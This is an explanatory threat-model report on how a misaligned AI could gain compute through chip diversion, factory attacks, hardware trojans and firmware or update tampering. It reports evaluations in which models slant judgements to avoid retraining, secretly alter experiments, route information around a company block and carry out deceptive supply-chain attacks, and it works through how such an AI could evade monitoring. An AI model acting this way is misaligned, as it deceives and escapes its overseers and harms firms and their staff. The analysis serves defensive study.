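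Experiments show that some models will slant a judgement when they care about its consequences. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct answer was "no". Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86% of the time when told that developers would use transcripts labelled "no" to train future models not to refuse, but only 17% of the time when told that they would use those labelled "yes", although the transcripts were the same.

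Under a stricter definition of compliance, the first figure fell to 7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Models from other developers were wrong much less often, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so other transcripts might have exposed errors in different models.

The same researchers also tested for sabotage in a simulated AI laboratory, where Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly changed it in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. The researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research,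 although two of the models often refused to take part in that research.

Another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations is closer to influence over staff. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, came to believe that the company had published a misleading safety result. When the company's systems blocked its email to outside auditors, Claude gave a hesitant junior colleague the evidence, explained which outside channels were open to her and helped her word a post, which she published. Its cause was arguably good, and it told her repeatedly that she did not have to act. But the block applied only to the AI's own account, so a colleague who trusted it could still take the information outside the company. Restrictions on what an AI may order or ship have the same gap, because an employee who trusts the AI could place the order or make the shipment for it.

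How would a firm notice slanted advice? Suppose two suppliers are equally good, so that a fair adviser would choose each of them half the time, and a slanted one chooses its favourite 55% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784 decisions

A large cloud company might handle that many quota requests in a short time, so the slant could show up in its records if someone looked. A laboratory signs only a few large chip contracts a year, far too few to reveal a slant statistically, but lawyers, engineers and finance staff argue over each one.

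Security alerts are harder to protect, because an AI that sorts them may need to dismiss only one. Coinbase had the separate warnings months before it saw the pattern, and an AI sorting them could have explained each one away. A firm could send a sample of the dismissed alerts to a person or to a model from another developer. A second copy of the same model would be a weaker check, since whatever led the first copy to dismiss an alert might lead the second to do the same.

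## Attacks on chokepoint firms and the diversion of chips

An attacker who gets into a chip firm, through its staff or a security flaw, could halt production, copy the firm's secrets or send its products to the wrong buyer. Only the last of these would yield compute, so an AI would need a different reason to do the other two.

### Stopping production

On the evening of 3 August 2018, malware spread through TSMC's factories in Taiwan and disabled computers and manufacturing tools. PCrisk's *TSMC Suffers WannaCry Attack* identifies it as WannaCry, a program that copies itself from machine to machine and had caused damage worldwide in 2017. The malware seems to have reached TSMC by accident. Staff made a mistake while installing software on a new tool, and the malware spread when they connected the tool to the network.

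TSMC (2018) reported that about 80% of the affected tools were working again by the afternoon of 5 August and that the rest recovered the next day. The company recorded a loss of NT$2.6 billion, or about $85 million. It had first expected to lose about 3% of the quarter's revenue, but later reduced that estimate to 2% and reported that it had made up about three-quarters of the affected shipments before the quarter ended.

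A deliberate attack in 2023 lasted much longer. On 3 February, MKS Instruments, an American company whose vacuum equipment and lasers go into chip-factory machines, discovered ransomware on its systems. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. MKS (2023) reported that the attack limited its ability to process orders, ship products and serve customers in two divisions, while a third division was unaffected. The company expected to lose at least $200 million of the roughly $1 billion in revenue it had forecast for the quarter, according to Manufacturing Dive. It announced in early May that it had restored its operations worldwide.

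The damage spread to at least one customer. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip-factory machines, told investors that a ransomware attack on a supplier would cost it $250 million in the next quarter. The company did not name the supplier, but The Record reports that several analysts identified it as MKS. A few missing parts can hold up a far more expensive machine. Late machines mostly delay new production lines, though, so such an attack would take a while to reduce chip output.

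In June 2023, intruders stole data from Kinmax, which supplies TSMC with servers and other IT equipment, but the breach caused no reported stoppage. The ransomware group LockBit demanded $70 million. Kinmax said the intruders had reached a testing environment and taken mainly instructions for setting up customers' systems. TSMC immediately stopped exchanging data with Kinmax and said the breach had exposed no customer data, according to Tech Monitor.

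In several attacks in 2026, hackers also stole files but caused little or no reported disruption. *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that hackers took personal information in February from Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines. In November, hackers broke into a cloud company that works with TSMC and published about 46,000 staff records. *Hackerek törték fel a TSMC felhőszolgáltatóját* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that one file contained the addresses, bank account numbers and emergency contacts of 499 TSMC employees. TSMC said its production systems were unaffected.

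Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, confirmed in early December that hackers had accessed some of its own servers. A ransomware group claimed to have 55 gigabytes of employee and supplier data. The demand was for $15 million, according to *Foxconn Confirms Server Hack Amid $15 Million Extortion Attempt* (Kovacs, 2026). Foxconn expects no material effect on its operations or finances, according to *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim* (Jones, 2026).

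An AI couldn't run on any of this data, but staff records would help it pose as an employee or decide whom to bribe. A theft that looks minor to the firm could therefore be the first step towards something else.

A larger stoppage hit the battery maker LG Energy Solution that month. The company detected an attack and shut down its own networks as a precaution, which halted its factories worldwide. Seven of the 15 were running again a day later (Antoniuk, 2026, *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*). An attacker may therefore be able to stop a factory without controlling its machines, if the owner cannot quickly tell how far the attack has spread.

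### Who would gain from a stoppage?

A short stoppage would hardly affect the amount of compute in the world. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If all of that production stopped for three days, the delay would affect

23,000,000 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 190,000 H100-equivalents

If the factories later recovered three-quarters of the lost production, as TSMC did in 2018, the lasting loss would be about 47,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the year's output. A stoppage that also ruined every unfinished wafer could eliminate about three months of production, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. A year-long stoppage would eliminate 23 million, more than chip companies had sold in total by the end of 2025, but every accelerator already installed would keep running.

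A chip shortage would hurt an AI that needs compute. If it raised rents by half, the 64 H100s in "Renting compute with false accounts, stolen credentials and stolen money" would cost about $2.1 million a year instead of $1.4 million. Developers short of chips might also retire older models sooner, including the one that caused the shortage. Defenders would suffer too, because they need compute to monitor AI agents and look for security flaws, but they could move machines from less urgent work, which an AI with only eight rented servers could not do.

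Stopping chip production is more useful to an AI that already controls a lot of compute and cares about its position relative to others. Suppose it has 1 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. If everyone else adds 23 million in a year and it adds none, its share falls to 2.3%. If production stopped for that year, its share would stay at 5%. The AI would gain no chips, but it might keep an advantage long enough to use it.

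An AI might also want to delay the model that will replace it. A factory is a poor target for this because the replacement's developer probably already has all the chips it needs. Barnett's higher figure for training a frontier model is 100,000 GPUs, and the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 200 such runs at once. The AI would do better to interfere with the training run itself.

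An AI whose goal doesn't require it to keep running could accept a chip shortage that a compute-seeking AI would try to avoid. It might be carrying out a sabotage order from a government, or it might have come to value slowing AI development above its own survival.

Finally, an AI could threaten to halt a chip firm's production to extort money, as human criminals do. At the rent assumed earlier, the $15 million demanded from Foxconn would pay for 64 H100s for more than ten years. But any rich company with weak security would be an equally good target, so an AI seeking a ransom would have no particular reason to choose a chip firm.

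### Two years inside NXP

Attackers can also copy a chip firm's secrets without halting its operations. A group that security researchers call Chimera had access to the network of NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor. The intruders got in with credentials from earlier data leaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. They then monitored employees' communications and copied chip designs and other intellectual property.

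Outside investigators found the intrusion at NXP because Chimera had also attacked Transavia, a Dutch airline. Van Gerven explains in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years* that investigators from the security company Fox-IT noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses. Without the attack on Transavia, Chimera might have stayed in NXP's network for longer. Innovation Origins reports that the group had also hit seven Taiwanese chip companies.

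It is still unclear exactly what the group took. NXP told investors that it expected no material effect on its business, and TechRadar's *Chinese hackers sneakily stole secrets from Dutch chip company* reports that the company was not very worried about the thieves copying its chips. NXP has an obvious reason to play down the theft, but copying a chip probably does take much more than the design.

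### From a stolen file to a working chip

Suppose an AI steals the complete layout of an Nvidia accelerator. The layout follows the rules of one TSMC process, such as the minimum width of wires and the minimum gap between them. Another foundry would have to redraw much of the chip before making it. TSMC could use the layout unchanged, but its engineers already make the same chip for Nvidia and would probably recognise a copy. The AI would also have to wait for space because the production lines are full.

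If the AI had its own factory, it would need TSMC's process recipe, which gives the temperatures, gases, timings and other settings for hundreds of steps. The insiders who leaked secrets from TSMC and ASML passed on this general kind of information. But a recipe works only with the machines it was written for. ASML sells the lithography machines to a handful of customers under export controls, and its engineers spend months installing each one.

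The factory also needs extremely pure materials. In January 2019, TSMC found that a substandard batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that carries the pattern onto the wafer, had contaminated wafers in one of its factories. That batch came from an established supplier, so a newcomer buying through intermediaries would probably receive more bad batches than TSMC does.

Then engineers have to raise the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Small errors add up over hundreds of steps. If 99.9% of chips survive each of 500 steps, the yield is

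0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

If only 99% survive each step, it is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

These figures are illustrative, but they show how a factory with nearly the right recipe can still produce almost no working chips. Engineers find the faulty steps by running wafers, measuring them and adjusting the machines, and much of what they know comes from experience.

A very capable AI could speed up some of this. It might redraw the chip in weeks and suggest better settings than human engineers would, but it couldn't make ASML deliver a machine sooner. An advanced wafer also takes around three months to go through the factory, so the AI could see the final result of only about four successive changes a year. It could learn faster by testing many changes in parallel and measuring wafers partway through.

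Working dies would then need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Even SMIC, with existing factories, thousands of engineers and government support, is well behind TSMC.

An AI could also sell stolen secrets, or trade them to a chipmaker or government for computing time. A stolen chip design might reveal flaws that help an attacker break into machines that use the chip. The Nvidia signing certificates that hackers stole in 2022 were useful without a factory ("Tampering with chips, firmware and updates").

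### How chips go missing

Diversion avoids the manufacturing problem because the chips are already finished. Most of what is known about it comes from smuggling to China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers since October 2022, but those customers still want them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes this demand to the chips' better performance, larger supply and more mature software.

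In a typical scheme, a front company in a country where the sale is legal orders the chips and names itself as the end user, the customer who will run them. It may buy through a reseller. After delivery, a logistics company repacks the chips and ships them on with false paperwork. The manufacturer sees an ordinary sale, and each later company may see only its own step.

In 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds or perhaps a few thousand chips into China that year. For 2024, it estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

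Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The first starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, and it gives a total of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each probably sells, which gives about 700,000.

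Together, the methods give a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The methods' agreement only mildly supports the total, because each depends on assumptions about sales that nobody has observed.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the cases since

In December 2025 American authorities announced that they had broken up a smuggling network in Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China.

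Prosecutors allege that a related group used straw purchasers, who buy goods on behalf of someone else. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. The head of a Virginia IT company allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled goods and told them not to mention China. When officials detained a shipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

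A larger case became public in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, at the direction of the three defendants. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro. One defendant, Wally Liaw, co-founded Supermicro. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

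The buyer claimed to be the end user, but prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China in unmarked boxes, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers when they came to check that August, but according to prosecutors these were dummies and the real machines had already left. Before a later government inspection, cameras recorded people loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to other boxes and dummies.

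Willy Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. On 8 December, prosecutors added another defendant, Sam Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of the cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

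Other cases are smaller but follow similar routes. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner. Most of these accusations have not yet been tried in court.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, as Morrison Foerster explains. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes further controls, including certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital shipping records.

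Export controls would do less against an AI than against these smugglers, who had to get the chips across a border and used much of their false paperwork to hide the destination. An AI could run just as well in Ohio as in Shanghai. It could form an American company, buy a few servers from a reseller and have them delivered to an American address without needing an export licence. Certified distributors might notice a strange customer, but checks on shipments leaving a port would not cover a domestic order.

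### What the servers still need

Eight servers with a total of 64 H100s would cost about $2 million at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues. Each server can draw around 10 kilowatts, including its processors, memory and fans, so the eight would need a site that can supply about 80 kilowatts before cooling. An ordinary American wall socket supplies less than 2 kilowatts. The servers also need fast links between them, an internet connection and someone to replace parts that fail.

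A colocation company, which rents data centre space for customers' own machines, can provide nearly all of this. For an hourly fee, its staff can often unpack the servers, connect the cables and press a reset button. An AI could arrange the contract by email, and the technician would only need to know which cable goes where. An AI without a body therefore depends on people for every physical step, but few of them have to help it knowingly.

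The AI would still need somebody to sign for the company, pass the identity checks and deal with problems the contract does not cover. A warehouse would require more trust, because the AI would have to hire an electrician, arrange a power supply and give someone the keys. That person could unplug the machines or sell them. H100s are easy to resell, and the AI would have difficulty reporting the theft to the police.

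Buying also takes a long time to pay off. If space, power and help cost $300,000 a year, and renting the same chips costs $1.4 million, the AI would recover the purchase price after

$2,000,000 ÷ ($1,400,000 − $300,000) ≈ 1.8 years

This ignores what the AI might get for reselling the chips. With the 10% monthly chance of losing its foothold assumed earlier, the AI would have only about a 10% chance of lasting 22 months. But owning machines might be safer than renting them, because no cloud company could cut off the AI's access or monitor its use. If the monthly risk fell to 2%, its chance of lasting 22 months would be about 64%. An AI that survived the purchase and installation might be quite hard to find.

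Large shipments are harder to hide. Ten thousand H100s would cost over $300 million and need at least 12 megawatts, which only a data centre can supply. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, the front company had no capacity to store or use most of what it ordered. The smugglers did not need that capacity, because their customers in China had places to put the servers. An AI with only a front company would have nowhere to run thousands of servers.

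### Compared with renting or stealing machine time

The table compares these routes with the two that use running machines. The costs for renting and diversion are for 64 H100s.

| Route | Time until the AI gets compute | Cost | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting under a false name | Minutes to days | About $1.4 million a year, or less if the AI doesn't pay the bill | The seller can see the account, the payments and unusually large orders |
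| Breaking into running machines | Hours to days | Little money, but many attempts may fail | The owner may notice missing accelerators or strange traffic |
| Stopping a factory | Never | A successful intrusion, and scarcer compute afterwards | The firm notices at once, and the public often within days |
| Stealing designs or recipes | Years, if ever | A factory, or a partner that has one | Low during the theft: Chimera stayed hidden for over two years |
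| Diverting chips | Weeks to months | About $2 million, plus a site and helpers | Sellers, shippers, inspectors and data-centre staff may each notice something |

Among the routes that don't use running machines, stealing designs is the quietest but also one of the least useful.

A misaligned AI would have more reason to divert chips if it needed more of them than cloud companies will rent to a stranger, especially now that SemiAnalysis finds almost no GPUs left to rent. Human smugglers have diverted tens of thousands of chips, far more than any known thief has obtained through cloud accounts. But large orders can bring the supplier's staff to the site. Epoch AI mentions a broker whose $120 million order was big enough that Nvidia's staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed.

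To pass such a visit, the AI would need either a convincing fake, like the dummy servers, or a partner with a real data centre. A partner willing to take that risk could instead let the AI use its existing accelerators.

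## Tampering with chips, firmware and updates

Tampering could give an AI hidden access to accelerators without taking them from their owners. It could also disable built-in controls, such as the off-switches described in "Where concentration helps the defence and where it hurts". A change made early enough could reach every unit of a given chip model.

### Where a change could enter

Chip engineers write code that describes what a circuit should do, and design software turns the code into a layout. They also buy ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, for example to connect a chip to its memory. The foundry then makes masks, the stencils its machines use to print the layout. Once the chip is in a server, the operating system controls it through a program called a driver. Vendors continue to send out driver and firmware updates for years.

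| Where | Who could make a change | How far it could spread | How someone might find it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Staff of the software company, or an intruder there | Every chip designed with the altered version | Check the design with another company's software | Fix the software and remake the chips |
| Bought-in circuit blocks | The supplier's staff, or an intruder there | Every chip that contains the block | Review and test the block, if the supplier shares its code | Remake the chips, unless firmware can turn the block off |
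| Fabrication | Foundry staff, or an intruder who reaches the design file | Every chip printed from the altered masks | Test chips electrically, or photograph a few under a microscope | Make new masks and replace the chips |
| Firmware | The vendor's staff, or an intruder who controls a server | One server, or every server that installs the vendor's release | Compare it with the vendor's original | Reinstall it, or replace the part if that fails |
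| Drivers | The vendor's staff, or a thief with the vendor's signing key | Every machine that installs the driver | Scan for malware, or compare it with the original | Remove the driver and block the key |
| Updates | An intruder in the vendor's build or delivery system | Every customer who installs the update | Watch for odd behaviour, or rebuild the update from its source code | Withdraw it, then search each machine for anything the intruder added |

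A change to design software could spread furthest, because Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply nearly all the software used to design advanced chips. There is no public case of this, but in 2015 someone did something similar to app developers by circulating an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone apps. The altered copy added malicious code to the apps developers built with it. According to emails from a later court case, 128 million people had downloaded infected apps.

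Tampering through altered chip-design software would be harder, because the software would have to find the right part of a circuit it had never processed before, change it, and still produce a working chip.

### Finding an altered circuit

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuit. It might leak a secret, shut the chip down on command or let one program read another's data. Engineers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for simple operations, and a trojan can consist of a few swapped cells.

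*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a microscope can find such changes. The researchers had design files and finished copies of four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, from oldest to newest). Since they could not alter finished chips, one team made ten changes to each design file. A second team then looked for the differences between the files and the chips without knowing where they were.

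The second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and used an electron microscope to take thousands of pictures of the lowest layers. Software then compared each cell with the design file.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
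| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

In total, the researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the newest chip, where one cell had replaced another. The software raised about one false alarm for every 6,600 cells, few enough for people to check by hand. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers hoped cleaner pictures and better software would catch the remaining changes.

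That turned out to be only partly right. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same pictures, averaging many images of each type of cell to remove noise, and found all 40 changes. But the original team had chosen its changes at random, and a careful attacker would choose cells that look alike.

In all four generations, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but look nearly the same from the back. In three of the four, some pairs had their visible connection points in exactly the same places, so sharper pictures of the same kind would not tell them apart. The two cells in such a pair usually give opposite outputs. Dorschel and colleagues used these pairs to design, but not manufacture, a version of a small open-source processor that gave every program the highest level of access.

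The proposed remedy for the 28-nanometre chip was to leave out the nine types of cell that made up the five worst pairs, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The designer has to leave the cells out before manufacture, since nobody can patch a circuit afterwards.

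### What this means for accelerators

Nvidia's newest GPUs come from a process several generations beyond 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike at smaller sizes, although they base this on a single 28-nanometre library. Accelerators are also far larger than the test chips. An H100 die covers about 814 square millimetres, while Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of the newest chip. At that rate, one microscope would need

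814 ÷ 0.962 × 36 ≈ 30,500 hours

or about three and a half years. Finer circuits would need more detailed pictures, which take longer. A company as rich as Nvidia could use many faster microscopes in parallel, so cost alone would not rule this out.

Photographing a chip this way destroys it, so a company can check only a few. That may be enough, because a change to the masks appears in every chip printed from them. If an attacker altered only 1% of the chips, the company would have to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one. But the attacker would then need a second set of masks, which costs millions of dollars and would be hard to hide from the rest of the foundry.

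Electrical tests leave the chip intact but can miss small changes. Measurements of a chip's power use and similar signals typically cannot detect a trojan smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). Even at the lower limit, such measurements on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would miss a trojan of fewer than about 8 million transistors.

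Designers can also try to leave an attacker little room. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on a 7-nanometre process, in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts from three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

An AI could try to tamper with chips from outside the factory. Dorschel and colleagues point out that an intruder could swap cells in a design file while it is being sent to the foundry or stored there. Intruders have reached such files before. The group that spent more than two years in NXP's network copied chip designs, though there is no sign that it altered any. Foundries and designers can protect the files with digital signatures, tight access controls and records of every change.

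The delay is a bigger problem for an AI that has lost its authorised compute. Even if it altered the file on the last day before production, it would have to wait six to nine months for the chips to be made, delivered and installed. If its risk of losing its foothold is 10% a month, as assumed earlier, it would have a 39% to 53% chance of keeping that foothold long enough to use the trojan.

The best-known report of tampered server hardware remains disputed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An investigation firm hired by Supermicro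 found no malicious chips on the boards it tested.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, so the story is poor evidence that such an attack has succeeded. The alleged attack added a part to a circuit board, which an inspector could find far more easily than a few swapped cells inside a chip.

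### When AI helps design the chip

An AI that a chip company uses in its design work would not have to break into the company's systems to tamper with a chip. Google has used a system called AlphaChip to arrange the parts of several generations of TPUs. Synopsys and Cadence sell AI tools that search for faster or smaller layouts, and assistants that write design code. AlphaEvolve, the system that improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google put the change into an upcoming TPU after verifying that the circuit still gave correct results.

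The damage an AI that helps design chips could do depends on its task. AlphaChip places blocks of circuitry on a chip, which gives it little control over what they do. A language model that writes the design code has much more control over what the circuitry does.

Any change would still have to get through the checks before manufacture. Engineers simulate the circuit on many test inputs and use formal verification to prove mathematically that it always has certain stated properties. As the design moves from code to layout, equivalence checking proves that each version computes the same thing as the one before. Final checks compare the layout with the circuit and with the foundry's rules.

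Equivalence checking should catch an AI that alters the circuit after engineers have approved the code. It would not catch a flaw that was already in the approved code, because both versions would contain it. Simulation can miss a flaw that appears only on a rare input. If a circuit misbehaved for just one 64-bit number, testing every possibility at a billion a second would take

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds

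or nearly 600 years. Formal verification can cover all the inputs at once, but only for properties that somebody thought to state.

Accidental chip flaws sometimes get through testing. In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that the error would affect about one in nine billion random divisions, and the flaw cost the company $475 million. An AI that wanted its change to survive testing could make it take effect only under a similarly rare condition.

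The checks would be weakest if one model wrote the design code, the tests and the list of properties to prove, because it could leave out any test or property that would expose its change. A human engineer, or a model from another developer, should write at least some of the tests. Chip companies already have a strong reason to be careful, since a serious mistake can require new masks and delay a chip by months. There is no public evidence that any AI design tool has inserted a malicious change, so this route remains conjecture.

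### The small computer that manages the server

Firmware changes take effect much sooner. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server or reinstall its operating system remotely. The BMC runs its own firmware, which antivirus software on the main operating system cannot scan.

Many server makers use BMC firmware from the American company AMI. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's controllers are in millions of devices, including some from Dell, Lenovo and Nvidia. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in this firmware, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker take full control of a BMC without a password. Researchers confirmed it in servers from HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo. AMI had a fix, but each server maker had to pass it on to its customers.

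On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA (2025) cites evidence of active exploitation but names no victims and gives no numbers. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110 devices on the open internet that probably ran AMI's firmware, but could not determine which still had the flaw. Many more BMCs sit on private networks, where only an intruder already inside could reach them.

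Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, warns that an attacker could use the flaw to alter firmware, restart servers endlessly or physically damage them. In 2019 it showed that altered BMC firmware could stay on a rented server from one customer to the next. This matters to frontier AI companies because they usually rent whole physical machines, and having a server to themselves does not protect them from altered firmware left by an earlier customer.

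An AI that controlled a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could regain access to the server after the owner had cleaned the operating system. But it would still have to use the accelerators to run its weights, and the owner could notice the displaced jobs or the extra power use.

Repairs to firmware can also fail. In January 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that let altered firmware pass Supermicro's authenticity check. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how the security company Binarly then got around the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, so an owner who had installed every update on time could still have been vulnerable. GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), a public record of one of the later flaws, lists no known exploitation.

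### Signed updates and stolen keys

Vendors sign their software with a secret key, called a signing key, so that customers' machines can recognise the software as genuine. Even customers who would never open a suspicious file often install signed updates automatically.

In 2018, hackers used ASUS's update tool to send malware to its customers. They signed the malware with ASUS's certificates, so computers treated it as legitimate. The security company Kaspersky detected more than 57,000 systems that had tried to install it, according to Axios' *"Operation Shadowhammer" hacker group invades ASUS computers* (2019). Kaspersky could count only machines running its software, so the real total was higher. The hackers were looking for around 600 specific machines, and the malware checked each computer it reached against a list of them. ASUS later released a new version of the tool with stronger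 checks on updates, as CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) notes.

The SolarWinds attack used the same approach against companies and governments. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to the report, starting in February 2020 the intruders added hidden code to a file that later went out in Orion updates. Krebs on Security (2020) reports that about 33,000 customers used Orion, and that SolarWinds told regulators fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed the altered version.

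The intruders went on to compromise nine federal agencies and 100 companies, about 0.6% of those 18,000. The Washington Times (2021) reports that federal cybersecurity officials did not know about the attack until a private security company identified it. That company, FireEye, found the altered update in December 2020 while investigating how the intruders had broken into its own systems.

A thief who steals a signing key still has to find a way to deliver the malware. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and then published some of what it had taken, including two certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and within days researchers found malware with Nvidia's signature. Nobody has published a count of the machines it infected.

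Most AI servers run Linux, so those two certificates posed little direct danger to them. The keys that protect Nvidia's accelerator firmware would be far more valuable to an AI, and Lapsus$ is not known to have obtained them. An AI with such a key would still need a way to install its firmware on each machine.

| Case | Reached | Known to be targeted or used |
|---|---|---|
| AMI firmware flaw | Millions of devices have AMI controllers, and 4,110 that probably run its firmware were visible online | Some, but CISA gives no number |
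| ASUS updates | More than 57,000 systems | About 600 on the hackers' list |
| SolarWinds updates | Fewer than 18,000 customers | 9 agencies and 100 companies |
| Nvidia certificates | Unknown | Criminals signed malware with them, but no count exists |

The ASUS and SolarWinds attackers wanted access to only a small share of the machines they reached. Each extra victim makes discovery more likely, and the SolarWinds attack was discovered by a victim that investigates break-ins professionally. An AI looking for compute could likewise ignore machines without accelerators. It might do better to tamper with an update for software that only AI data centres use, which would reach fewer unwanted machines.

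### What AI agents have done so far

AI agents have already tried supply-chain attacks on software. In one case, an agent put a false program image in OpenAI's software store. No AI is known to have altered hardware.

After Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute built simulations to see whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports the results. The Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

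Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for projects outside the exercise, used made-up identities to deceive developers, and sometimes made useful contributions first to gain their trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it carried out such attacks in 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, about 40 in 10,000 similar runs would still involve an attack. The 32% rate in the Institute's October study came from a different set of challenges.

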